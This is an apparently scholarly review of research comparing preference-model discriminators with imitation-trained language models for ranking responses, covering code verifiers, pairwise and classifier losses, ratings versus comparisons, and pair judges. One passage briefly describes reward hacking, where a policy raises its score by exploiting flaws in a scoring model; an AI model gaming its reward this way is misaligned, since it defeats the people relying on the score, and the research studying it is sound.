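With one candidate there is nothing to choose, so every ranker is 50% accurate. The first ranking is perfect, and its accuracy rises with the number of candidates, k. The second ranks a wrong program highest, and a larger k makes that program more likely to be among the candidates. If each ranking applies to half the functions, overall accuracy rises at first and then falls as k grows.

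Some of the curves also failed to rise steadily as k grew, which Askell and colleagues call a robustness failure of preference modelling. Cobbe's team found the same problem in their mathematics verifier beyond 400 candidates, but in Askell's code experiments it appeared with no more than 100.

Askell and colleagues used a similar procedure for Lambada. They sampled wrong words from language models to make at most two training pairs per passage. At test time, both rankers ordered 100 sampled answers, and if all 100 were wrong, the passage counted as a failure for both.

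### Clear gains on ranked tasks, little difference on binary ones

On all three ranked tasks, the discriminators were much more accurate than the imitation models, and on average their lead grew with model size. There was little difference at any size on the six binary tasks. For Code Correctness, this comparison includes only models up to 13 billion parameters, because generating the samples for the largest model would have taken too much computation.

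Askell and colleagues summarise these results by averaging the accuracy gains within each class. The pattern in the separate tasks is better evidence than these averages, which are hard to interpret because a gain of five percentage points means different things on different measures. Random guessing gets half of the summary pairs right but far fewer of the groups in Justice, Deontology and Virtue, where a model gets credit only if it judges every item in a group correctly.

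The grouping makes the binary result more convincing. Suppose a group has four items and a model's errors are independent. A model that classifies 90% of single items correctly would get 66% of the groups right, and one that classifies 92% correctly would get 72%. Grouping turns a two-point lead into a six-point lead, yet the discriminators still showed no clear advantage on these three tasks.

Askell and colleagues also checked the calibration of preference models on the summary test set. All but the smallest model were very well calibrated, meaning that the gaps between their scores closely predicted how often people chose each summary. The models had gone through an extra stage of training on questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange, and the test summaries came from the same source as the training ones.

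Good calibration on ordinary pairs would be compatible with the falling curves in Code Correctness even if the task were the same. A calibrated model gives some bad responses high scores and some good ones low scores, and these errors balance out across many typical pairs. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 responses favours those the model overrates. Anyone planning to use a preference model for best-of-n selection should therefore test it on the responses it selects as well as on random pairs.

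### The 2021 explanation, premise by premise

Askell and colleagues describe the result as quite intuitive, and they explain it with the filter-or-dilute argument. Applied to their nine tasks, it needs three premises:

1. The good examples in a ranked dataset vary in quality, while those in a binary dataset are all fully good.
2. A model trained to imitate examples of varying quality ranks mediocre responses too highly.
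3. A preference model avoids this problem, because each pair shows which of two responses is better.

The first premise fits Learn to Summarize, where the better of two poor summaries is still poor, and Utilitarianism, where the more pleasant of two scenarios may be quite unpleasant. It does not fit HellaSwag, where each question has one ending marked as correct and the imitation model trained only on those endings. The discriminator clearly did better there, even though the imitation model's training data had no second-rate endings to filter out.

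The second premise follows from cross-entropy when it is applied to a model's outputs. But the 2021 experiments tested how well the models rank existing texts, and log-probability can rank texts badly for other reasons. In the Utilitarianism dataset, for example, "I missed the bus" is a more common sentence than "I won a cruise", and a scenario isn't more likely because it is pleasant. An imitation model could therefore rank such pairs badly even if all its training scenarios were pleasant.

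*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* examined models that had learned from both good and bad responses through preference training. Most of them still gave the preferred response a higher likelihood in less than 60% of cases on common preference datasets. Part of the gap on the ranked tasks may therefore come from using log-probability to rank responses, whatever the quality of the imitated examples. This would matter less for training a model to write summaries than for training one to judge them.

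If the third premise is right, a preference model learns something useful from each pair, so it should also learn from pairs of correct and incorrect programs. The imitation model trains on only the correct half of that data. The filter-or-dilute argument explains why imitation does badly on ranked data, but not why the incorrect programs add so little on binary data.

### What the comparison varied

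The experiments trained every discriminator with the pairwise loss, so the finding that binary discrimination adds little applies only to pass/fail data under that loss. A pointwise verifier trained on the same programs might have performed differently.

The 2021 experiments also never used both rankings and pass/fail labels for the same task. The ranked tasks differed from the binary ones in subject, response length and source of data, and any of these differences could have affected the result. A cleaner test would take one set of responses ranked by people, convert the rankings to pass/fail labels, and train one model on the rankings and another on the labels.

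The division of tasks into binary and ranked is open to dispute, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that changing a task's objective could change its class. HellaSwag is the most doubtful case. They class it as ranked because its correct endings are only the most sensible of the options. But the dataset marks one ending as right and the rest as wrong, without ranking the wrong ones, and the test measures whether the model picks the right one. Lambada also has one marked answer per passage, yet it is classed as binary. If HellaSwag is reclassified as binary, the rule that discriminators add little on binary tasks has a large exception, and only two ranked tasks remain.

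HellaSwag also has a possible shortcut, because language models wrote all of its wrong endings. A discriminator can therefore do well by learning to recognise machine-written text, which the imitation model can't learn from bad endings because it is trained without them. In the separate study of pre-training, preference models that had first learned to tell human comments from machine-written ones did significantly better on HellaSwag, and Askell and colleagues suspect the machine-written endings are the reason. They took care to rule out this shortcut in Code Correctness.

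### When the answer is a single label

The form of the answers may also explain the results on binary tasks. Askell and colleagues do not propose this explanation, which is an inference from their loss functions and the way they presented the tasks.

In the four binary Ethics tasks, the imitation model reads a text and learns to predict a label such as "good" or "bad". Let z_right and z_wrong be the logits of the right and wrong labels, and p_right and p_wrong their probabilities. The loss on the right label is −log p_right, which splits exactly into two parts:

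−log p_right = −log [p_right / (p_right + p_wrong)] − log (p_right + p_wrong).

Softmax makes the ratio p_wrong / p_right equal to exp(z_wrong − z_right), so

−log p_right = log(1 + exp(z_wrong − z_right)) − log (p_right + p_wrong).

The first term is the pairwise loss, with the two logits as the scores. The second term is close to zero when the two labels share nearly all the probability. Suppose the right label has a probability of 0.70, the wrong label 0.29, and all other tokens together 0.01. The imitation loss is then 0.357 and the pairwise loss is 0.347, a difference of only 0.01.

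Brief fine-tuning should satisfy this condition, because every training example ends in one of the two labels. From then on, raising the probability of "good" lowers the probability of "bad". The imitation model therefore gets almost the same training as a preference model, even though the wrong label never appears in its data. It also chooses the same way, by picking the label with the higher logit.

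Equal losses don't guarantee equal performance, because the two models compute their scores differently. The preference model reads the text with each label attached and uses a separate scoring head, while the imitation model uses its ordinary output layer before any label appears. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared these two sources of scores using the same data, loss and starting model. Scores from a language model's own probabilities tended to generalise worse than scores from a separate head, especially on data unlike the training data. The Ethics collection has a harder test set for each task, where such a difference would be more likely to appear, but the graphs that compare imitation with preference modelling show only the easier sets.

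A version of the same argument applies to Lambada when the missing word is a single token. The imitation loss is then

−log p_right = log(1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_right)),

where the sum runs over every other token in the vocabulary. Suppose the right word is "coffee" and the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.3 and "soup" 0.1. One training step pushes down the logit of "tea" with a strength of 0.3 and that of "soup" with 0.1. So imitation already penalises every wrong word in proportion to how tempting it is, whereas the discriminator trained on at most two sampled wrong answers per passage. Askell and colleagues make a compatible point when they say that Lambada closely matches the pretraining objective, which makes the imitation baseline very strong.

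The argument does not hold for whole programs. Suppose a correct 200-token function contains "<=" where an incorrect one has "<". The two tokens compete for probability just as labels do, and the imitation model may learn to assign "<=" a log-probability that is higher by 2. But the ranking uses the average log-probability over all 200 tokens, so this difference contributes only 0.01. An unusual variable name elsewhere in the function could outweigh it. A discriminator gives one score to the whole program and can learn that the comparison sign matters more than the names.

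If this explanation is right, the form of the answer accounts for much of the 2021 pattern, since five of the six binary tasks have answers of a word or a label and all three ranked tasks have longer texts. Discriminators should then also beat imitation on binary tasks with long answers. They did not do so on Code Correctness, the only such task in the 2021 experiments. On school mathematics, another such task, verifiers did much better than imitation.

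### The apparent conflict with the mathematics verifiers

In the same year, Cobbe and colleagues published results on GSM8K that seem to contradict the finding on binary tasks. Their verifiers clearly outperformed imitation, even though their labels were also pass/fail.

Askell and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the two teams worked under different conditions. Cobbe's team had only thousands of mathematics problems, whereas the Anthropic models had trained on millions of Python files. Before learning from correct functions, the Anthropic code models went through a dedicated training stage on 100 billion tokens of Python, which gave imitation a much stronger start.

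The reply contains two explanations for the difference, more data and a stronger baseline. More data alone would not explain it, because Cobbe's verifiers gained no advantage on small training sets and a large one on the full set. If that trend continued, a discriminator trained on hundreds of thousands of functions should have had a bigger lead. The stronger baseline is a better explanation. A model trained on a lot of ordinary Python will assign higher probability to working code than to broken code, so its log-probabilities already carry much of the information a discriminator could add. GPT-3 models fine-tuned on a few thousand mathematics problems are less likely to have this advantage.

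The two teams also used different baselines. Cobbe's imitation baseline gave one answer per problem, while the verifier chose the best of 100. Askell and colleagues had both rankers choose from the same 100 programs. Suppose a single answer is correct 30% of the time, the most likely of 100 answers 45%, and the verifier's choice 50%. With the same models, Cobbe's design would show a gain of 20 percentage points from verification, and Askell's would show a gain of 5.

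This difference in design probably explains only part of the conflict. Cobbe's baseline sampled at temperature zero, so the model wrote the most probable token at every step. The result is usually one of the more probable solutions overall, so it is a rough substitute for ranking 100 samples by log-probability. Measuring how rough would require ranking the original samples both ways.

Later work has used shared candidates for the same reason as Askell and colleagues. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) compares models that write tests to check software repairs. It gives every model the same fixed set of candidate repairs, so that none scores higher because its set was easier. A verifier trained by reinforcement learning rejected 87.4% of the incorrect repairs, against 73.0% for one trained by imitation. It also accepted more of the correct repairs, so the improvement did not come from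 stricter judging alone.

### Later tests on code

Ranking programs by their probability is still common. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) lists it as one of four standard approaches, along with matching the code to the requirements, running tests, and asking a language model to judge. Several studies provide evidence on whether a trained discriminator does better.

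Inala, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft ran the closest test of the 2021 result on code in *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (2022). They had a model write 100 programs for each of a set of problems from APPS, a collection of coding competition and interview questions. They then trained rankers with a pointwise cross-entropy loss to predict whether a program would pass its tests, without running it. For programs by GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, they compared several ways of choosing one program from the same 100.

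| Method of choosing | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.4% |
| Highest probability under GPT-Neo | 1.0% |
| Ranker trained on pass/fail labels | 4.2% |
| Ranker trained on kinds of wrong output | 6.5% |

The pass/fail ranker was right four times as often as choosing by GPT-Neo's own probabilities, which did slightly worse than random choice. Choosing by probability was slightly better than random choice at finding programs that ran without crashing (43.6% against 41.1%). The ranker's advantage contradicts the 2021 result and agrees with the prediction that discriminators should help on binary tasks with long answers.

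The table may overstate the improvement, because Inala and colleagues selected the best version of each ranker on the same 600 problems that they used for these figures. They had also chosen problems that the stronger model Codex could solve at least once in 100 attempts. On the 5,000 harder problems of the APPS test set, their best rankers raised Codex's accuracy from 3.8% to only 4.5%. But on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, the rankers raised it from 26.3% to 32.3% without further training.

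More detailed labels helped GPT-Neo's ranker considerably. Inala and colleagues divided both crashes and wrong outputs into finer types. They suggest that the harder classification task prevents overfitting when most of the training programs are wrong. With Codex, the benefit was smaller and less consistent. The pass/fail ranker reached 37.6%, and the four rankers with more detailed labels ranged from 36.5% to 39.6%.

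Inala's team and Askell's team can both be right if the value of a discriminator depends on how well the generator knows the task. GPT-Neo solved 1.4% of these problems on one attempt, and only about 8% of its original training data was code from GitHub. Its probabilities were a poor guide to whether an answer to a competition problem would work. The Anthropic models had far more training in Python, and most functions from public repositories are probably more routine than competition problems. But the Microsoft experiments also used a different loss and kind of network for the ranker, so they don't show that the generator's strength caused the difference in results.

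A model's internal activity may also contain more information about correctness than its probabilities do. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) identifies a pattern in a language model's internal activity that separates correct programs from incorrect ones, and uses it to rank new programs. A discriminator's scoring head takes the same internal activity as input, which would help to explain how the discriminator can improve on the log-probabilities of the model it started from.

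Some later evidence supports the 2021 finding on code. *The Larger the Better?* (2024) used the 7-billion-parameter version of the model Code Llama to write 2,000 programs for each problem, then ranked them by average log-probability using Code Llama models of four sizes. Adding a trained verifier called LEVER to the ranking brought no improvement on a set of basic Python problems. This support is weak because LEVER normally uses the results of running each program, and the study assumed that no tests were available. The paper says the failure was to be expected without tests.

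*Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking* (2025) reports a better result for a trained ranker. A 1.3-billion-parameter ranker chose among ten programs from a 6.7-billion-parameter generator, and together they reached 67.07% accuracy, close to models with 33 billion parameters. The comparison models gave the most probable solution they had sampled. The result shows that the combination is useful, but it doesn't separate the ranker's contribution from that of the larger choice of programs.

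### An informal re-test on LeetCode

To re-test the 2021 claim about binary discrimination directly, Shen, in *Welcome to Wei Shen’s LLM Blog*, used problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The training set had 1,890 problems that the site published before July 2023, and the test set had 200 from its weekly contests over the following year. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote the solutions. The experiment used part of the older set for validation, so it could test the models on both familiar kinds of problem and newer ones.

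A model trained by imitation could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when each problem had a single pair of correct and incorrect solutions, but not when each had several pairs. Shen attributes the disagreement with the 2021 result to the greater difficulty of the LeetCode problems.

The difference may arise because several pairs are harder to rank correctly than one. With one pair, the imitation model only has to give the correct program a higher probability than the incorrect one, but with several it has to rank every correct program above every incorrect one, including correct programs that solve the problem in an unusual way. This is hard to do with log-probabilities because all the correct solutions share a fixed total probability.

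The evidence is limited because it comes from a blog post about one programming dataset, with solutions from one model and a test set of 200 problems. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, so the explanation remains a guess, though a plausible one because the APPS results are consistent with it. A convincing test would take easy and hard problems from one source and train both kinds of ranker on each.

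### Pass/fail and graded evidence on the same task

The 2021 experiments compared binary and ranked evidence only across different tasks. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compares pass/fail and graded evidence within the same task, though it uses them as rewards to train a policy. The policy writes code, and a verification program tries to prove that the code is correct. The proof consists of many obligations, so the program can report either whether the whole proof succeeded or how much of it did.

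One version of the training used a pass/fail reward, which was 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else. Another used a graded reward, which gave partial credit for the obligations that the code satisfied. The setup was otherwise the same, including the number of training steps. The two rewards led to similar success rates at repairing the annotations that guide a proof, 75.2% for pass/fail and 76.7% for graded. The success rate at writing code was 71.0% with the pass/fail reward and 93.5% with the graded one.

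The paper attributes the large gap to groups in which every attempt fails. A pass/fail reward gives all of these attempts 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group. The graded reward still shows which failures came closest. The same kind of information separates the Moon answers C and D, which are both unacceptable.

Imitation did worst on both tasks. The imitation model did worse than the untrained model, even though it trained on the benchmark's own reference proofs, which the other two models never saw. According to the paper, finished proofs show what a successful repair looks like but not what to try when the current attempt is failing. In 2021, code had looked like a binary task with little to gain beyond imitation. In this experiment, graded evidence brought a large gain on the same pass/fail question, although a result about rewards for a policy may not apply to training a scoring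 model.

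## Judging responses one at a time or in pairs

The 2021 experiments used the pairwise loss throughout. The Bradley–Terry model justifies the pairwise loss for human comparisons, but it doesn't show that the loss is necessary. A trainer could instead split the comparisons into single examples, or ask people to rate each response separately.

### Keeping the order without the pairwise loss

In best-of-n sampling, the system returns the response with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a preference model doesn't have to predict how often one response beats another. It only has to be order consistent, meaning that its score r̂ ranks any two responses the same way as the true score r:

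(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0.

An ordinary classifier can provide such a score. The trainer labels each winner 1 and each loser 0, ignores which responses formed a pair, and uses the classifier's logit (its output before the sigmoid function) as the score.

This can work because better responses win more often. Suppose the four Moon answers have true scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, annotators choose between them as Bradley–Terry predicts, and each answer meets the other three equally often. Answer A beats B 73% of the time, C 88% and D 95%, an average of 85%. A well-trained classifier learns each answer's average win rate.

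| Answer | True score | Average win rate | Classifier's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.85 | 1.77 |
| B | 1 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| C | 0 | 0.37 | −0.52 |
| D | −1 | 0.15 | −1.77 |

The logits preserve the order of the answers but change the spacing. Neighbouring answers are 1 apart in true score, but their logits are 1.25, 1.04 and 1.25 apart. This makes no difference to best-of-n, but it can matter in reinforcement learning, which maximises an average score. Always giving answer B has an average true score of 1, and so does giving A half the time and C the other half, but the mixture has a higher average logit, 0.63 against 0.52.

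Sun and colleagues also prove that a model which agrees with the annotators will mostly agree with the true order, but the guarantee requires nearly perfect data. If the model agrees with the annotators on 99.5% of pairs, and the annotators are right at least 97% of the time on every pair, the theorem guarantees only that the model orders at least 70% of pairs correctly. Experiments are a better guide for ordinary, noisy annotations.

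### A good response that met only a better one

The classifier's weakness is that a response's label depends on which response it was compared with. If B is compared only with A, and C only with D, a careful annotator will prefer A and C, which labels the correct answer B "bad" and the mistaken answer C "good". The pairwise loss only requires A to score above B and C above D, so it leaves the order of B and C open.

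One unlucky pairing does little harm, because the classifier learns from many similar responses. If clumsy but correct answers meet random opponents across thousands of prompts, they will win more often than mistaken ones. In general, a response with score r has an expected label of

average over opponents of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_opponent))),

which rises with r as long as all responses face the same mix of opponents.

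The classifier can go wrong when a response's quality is systematically linked to which responses it is compared with. Suppose a strong language model writes answers like A and B, a weak one writes answers like C and D, and annotators compare only answers by the same model. Under Bradley–Terry, A and C both win 73% of the time, and B and D both win 27%. The classifier then gets no signal to score A above C, and learns to score C above B. Collecting more data in the same way would only make it more confident.

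The classifier doesn't restore the missing zero point either. When annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, the one they prefer is labelled "good" and the other "bad", so half of the labels are "good" however easy or hard the prompt is.

### Over 12,000 tests with simulated annotators

Sun and colleagues compared the two losses on two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Their six base models were Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, each with and without supervised fine-tuning. They also varied the amount of data, the quality of the annotations and how they chose pairs, for a total of over 12,000 training runs.

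An existing preference model replaced human annotators. It assigned each response a "true" score, and the simulated annotator chose the better of two responses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the gap between their scores. A larger β makes the annotator more reliable. Across the settings, the annotator's error rate ranged from 5% to 38%.

In testing, each trained scorer picked one of 500 responses that the language model had written to each prompt, and the simulated annotator's underlying model scored the chosen response. Classifiers generally picked better responses than scorers trained with the pairwise loss. This held at every training set size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, and the classifiers' performance fell less as the annotations got worse. But the pairwise loss did better when fewer than 10% of the annotations were wrong.

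The simulated annotators' errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which should, if anything, have favoured the pairwise loss, so the classifiers' lead is more convincing. However, both responses in each pair came from the same language model, which helped the classifiers by largely avoiding the problem of unequal opponents.

The design has other limits. The scorers were small networks or collections of decision trees trained on fixed numerical representations of the text, whereas developers usually fine-tune the whole language model. The model that supplied the labels also graded the results, so the experiments measured how well each method recovers one model's consistent preferences, without the disagreements among real annotators. Best-of-500 depends only on the order of the scores, so the tests could not reveal any harm from changes in the spacing between them.

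### Comparisons across prompts

Sun and colleagues argue that comparing responses to different prompts gives more accurate labels than the usual method of comparing responses to the same prompt, because the responses tend to differ more in quality and annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference is large.

Suppose a model's two answers to an easy question have true scores of 2 and 1, and its two answers to a hard question have true scores of 0 and −1. Within each question the gap is 1, so annotators choose correctly 73% of the time. The four pairs that match an easy-question answer with a hard-question answer have gaps of 2, 3, 1 and 2, and annotators get 86% of them right on average. Sun and colleagues prove that comparing responses across prompts improves the labels on average whenever the scores for each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak, under mild conditions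 on how accuracy grows with the gap.

In their experiments, scorers trained on cross-prompt comparisons did better with both loss functions. To find out why, the team scored ten responses to each prompt and built two artificial datasets, one pairing the two middle responses and one pairing the best with the worst. Same-prompt training on the similar pairs often failed to produce a useful scorer, and adding cross-prompt comparisons helped a lot. Cross-prompt comparisons made little difference with the best-and-worst pairs. The average score gap between randomly chosen responses to the same prompt was close to that of the similar pairs, so cross-prompt comparisons should often help in practice.

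However, the simulated annotator used one scale for all prompts, and a person may not. Someone asked whether an explanation of the Moon's phases is better than a cake recipe may find the question odd and answer less reliably, which could cancel the benefit of larger gaps.

A related idea has worked for judging images. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines HPSv3, a model trained on 1.3 million comparisons between images. HPSv3 predicts people's preferences better than the vision-language model it started from, but its accuracy at matching captions to images on the Winoground test fell from 83.4% to 66.9%. Su and colleagues suspect that two images for the same prompt often differ in style as well as accuracy, so a model can learn to judge by style. They added pairs that show one image with two prompts, only one of which describes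 it correctly. Because the image is the same in both, the model has to choose by how well each prompt matches it. On prompts that specify several objects and their arrangement, the resulting scorer improved image generation by an average of 4.0% through best-of-n selection and 5.5% through reinforcement learning.

### Do people compare more reliably than they rate?

A trainer who collects new data must choose whether to ask annotators to rate responses one at a time or compare them in pairs. Ratings seem to carry more information, since anyone who has rated two responses can work out which is better, while a comparison doesn't reveal the ratings. By that reasoning, ratings should always identify the better response at least as reliably as comparisons do.

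Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, showed that the reasoning fails for people. They ran seven experiments, each with 100 online workers randomly assigned to give numbers or to compare items in pairs. They converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets against the correct answers. Two tasks, rating advertising taglines and judging how relevant images were to a search, had no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement between workers.

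| Task | Error: comparing | Error: rating | Median time: comparing | Median time: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
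| Relevance of images | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing two items gave fewer errors and took less time than rating them one at a time in every task. Shah and colleagues infer that people do not compare two things by first putting a number on each. Comparisons also avoid the problem that some people rate more harshly than others, or that their ratings drift as they go along. The largest gains came on factual quantities such as distances. For taglines, the task closest to judging text, disagreement fell by only two percentage points, so the reduction in time may matter more than the gain in accuracy.

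The comparisons still had an error rate above 10% in six of the seven tasks. In Sun's simulations, classifiers beat the pairwise loss at error rates in that range.

Even if people make fewer errors when comparing than when rating, ratings may give better final scores, because each comparison supplies only one bit of information. Shah and colleagues analysed this for n judgements spread evenly over d items. With ratings, the average squared error of the estimated scores is dσ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the rating noise. With comparisons under Thurstone's model, the error is d/n times the variance of the comparison noise, times a multiplier whose exact value is uncertain. In the most favourable case, the upper bound on that multiplier is 80. Comparisons are therefore certain to give a smaller error only if their noise variance is at least 80 times smaller than that of ratings, although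 a much smaller difference may be enough. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. When they fitted the models to their own data, comparisons gave better estimates in the tasks where comparison noise was low enough.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Most preference datasets contain either ratings or comparisons, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference between two trained models comes from the format or from the responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators first rated each of two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could also reject both responses as invalid.

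The two kinds of judgement mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons can therefore separate responses that get the same rating on a five-point scale. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also found that comparisons derived from the ratings worked poorly for training with the pairwise loss.

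They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in several ways and tested the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better response. The ratings model learned to predict helpfulness from 0 to 4 by minimising the squared error. The best comparison model multiplied the pairwise loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, m = 1, 2 or 3:

loss = m · log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good)).

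Another version kept the weight at 1 but required a larger gap between the scores when the preference was stronger.

| Training data | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | squared error | 93.0% |
| Comparisons | ordinary pairwise | 91.5% |
| Comparisons | pairwise with required gap | 91.5% |
| Comparisons | pairwise weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then comparisons | squared error, then weighted pairwise | 93.7% |

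The best model of each kind performed about equally. Their scores differed by 0.3 percentage points, or about nine test pairs if every pair counted the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the annotations. The ordinary pairwise loss treats slight and strong preferences alike, while ratings of 4 and 1 already show a large difference.

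The experiment provides less evidence about which format is easier for people, because the annotators rated both responses before comparing them. Rating first may have made their comparisons more careful, or more consistent with the ratings.

RewardBench also tests only whether a model puts responses in the right order, so it doesn't measure the main advantage of ratings, which is that each score has a set meaning. The ratings model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, and a 3 means "mostly helpful". The scores of the best pairwise model on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7. A developer choosing data for imitation can therefore keep every response that the ratings model scores above 3, but has no such cut-off for the pairwise model.

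### Training a verifier on pairs

Askell and colleagues conceded that predicting correctness directly would suit pass/fail data better than training on pairs. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested both approaches on GSM8K mathematics problems and on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

Their method adds a verifier to rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The correct samples train the next generator, and all the samples train the verifier. To train on pairs, Hosseini and colleagues matched correct solutions with incorrect ones to the same problem. They trained the verifier with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the pairwise loss to a language model's own probabilities. The score in the loss is

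r = β log [P_verifier(solution | problem) / P_reference(solution | problem)],

where the reference is the imitation-trained model that the verifier started from and β sets how closely the verifier stays to it. For comparison, they trained a verifier on single labels in the style of Cobbe's team, using the same solutions.

The pair-trained verifier was better at choosing among many candidates. On GSM8K, the label-trained verifier failed to make good use of more than four candidates. On MBPP, it fell behind when there were more than 16.

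This result favours pairs, but the two verifiers differed in more than their loss. The pair-trained one ranked solutions by their probability, and the label-trained one predicted whether each solution was correct. That difference probably doesn't explain the result, since Razin and colleagues found that a language model's probabilities tend to make worse scores than a separate head when the loss is the same. A weak baseline is a more plausible explanation. Cobbe's own label-trained verifiers kept improving up to 400 candidates on GSM8K, whereas Hosseini's stalled at four. To save computation, Hosseini's team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged, and they limit their claim to that setting. It is unclear whether pairs would still do better with full fine-tuning.

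### Language models that see one response or two

All the preference models described so far score one response at a time, even when trained on pairs. A language model can also act as a judge that reads both responses together and picks the better one. Seeing both might help it detect a small difference, such as a missing step.

Wang and colleagues tested this with the same base model and the same comparisons. A judge that read both responses and output only the number of the better one scored 90.0% on RewardBench, compared with 91.5% for a model that scored each response separately and was trained with the ordinary pairwise loss. Training the judge to write an explanation first, modelled on those of the annotators, lowered its accuracy to 88.1%. They suspect that judging a pair is harder because the model must in effect assess both responses and then compare them. They caution that their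 dataset was small, and that larger or more structured sets of explanations might lead to a different conclusion.

Other evidence is mixed. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists results for two 27-billion-parameter models from the AI company DeepSeek, one that scores single responses and one that takes pairs as input.

| Benchmark | Scores one response | Reads a pair |
|---|---|---|
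| RewardBench | 81.7% | 87.1% |
| PPE, preferences | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| PPE, correctness | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| RMB | 57.9% | 58.2% |

The model that judges pairs has a slightly higher average, 69.0% against 68.6%, but its lead comes from RewardBench. The paper also reports a second average that excludes RewardBench because of known contamination (test material that has leaked into training data). On that average, the single-response model leads by 64.3% to 62.9%.

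Judging pairs also has practical drawbacks. The order of the responses can sway a judge. When Wang and colleagues added a copy of each training pair with the responses swapped, their judge that writes explanations improved from 86.8% to 88.1%. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of candidates. Scoring 100 candidates separately takes 100 judgements, but comparing every pair takes 4,950. A knockout tournament needs only 99, though a single wrong judgement can eliminate the best response. In Wang's study, scoring a response separately takes about as much computation as generating one token, while a written explanation can take hundreds of tokens.

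For choosing the best of many responses, scoring each one separately takes less computation than comparing them in pairs and, on this evidence, is about as accurate. A judge that explains its choice is more useful when a person makes the final decision and can check the reasoning.

### Using both kinds of evidence

Comparisons are easy to collect in large numbers, while ratings and labels supply a fixed scale. Several recent methods train on both.

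Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two scoring heads on one network. One head gives a single score and trains on comparisons. The other predicts ratings for several qualities, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The total loss is the sum

pairwise loss on the comparisons + squared error on the ratings,

and both parts adjust the shared network. The comparisons and the ratings can come from different prompts and responses.

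The aim was to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring model without writing better responses. Zhang and colleagues trained scorers based on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and used them on prompts from a different source. They applied each scorer in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection with up to 405 responses, and used a larger preference model as the standard of true quality.

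Combining the scores of two separately trained models helped in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-n it did worse than a model trained on comparisons alone, because the ratings model was weak. The joint model outperformed all the alternatives in both tests. Its comparison head alone did about as well as both heads together, which suggests that the ratings helped by improving the shared network rather than by correcting the final score.

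Zhang and colleagues support this with a theorem. Under certain assumptions, including that ratings and preferences are positively correlated, a response's average predicted rating is at least c·r − ε, where r is the comparison head's score and c and ε are constants. A higher r raises this lower bound but not necessarily the rating, and the bound is weak if c is small or ε is large. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, although they measured true quality with a model that was itself trained on preferences.

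The rating-scale method in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* combines the evidence within a single output. When two responses are compared, moving some of the winner's probability from rating k to rating k + 1 improves the training objective in proportion to the chance that the loser has rating k, because a tie at k becomes a win. For example, if the loser has a 30% chance of rating 2, moving 0.1 of the winner's probability from 2 to 3 adds 0.03.

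Simply confining each response's rating to the part of the scale that matches its label of "good", "normal" or "bad" can stall training. If the winner is good and the loser bad, any rating in the good range beats any rating in the bad range, so the model learns nothing more from comparing them. The method therefore changes the objective to keep pushing winners up and losers down within their ranges. It can train on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled pairs, which reduces the cost of labelling.

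A third way to combine them is to keep the pass/fail label as the main signal and compare only responses with the same label. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* for models that fix software bugs, partly so that the models could learn from groups in which every attempt fails.

Wu and colleagues sort the attempts at each task into a passing group and a failing group. The model in training then acts as its own judge and compares attempts within a group. Among failures it looks for progress towards a fix, and among successes for efficient, well-tested work. It also says how strong each preference is, and the judge, unlike the model attempting the task, sees a correct fix for reference. A Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into scores for that one group, which Wu and colleagues rescale to a number q between −1 and 1. The reward is

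1 + a₁q for an attempt that passes, and a₀q for one that fails.

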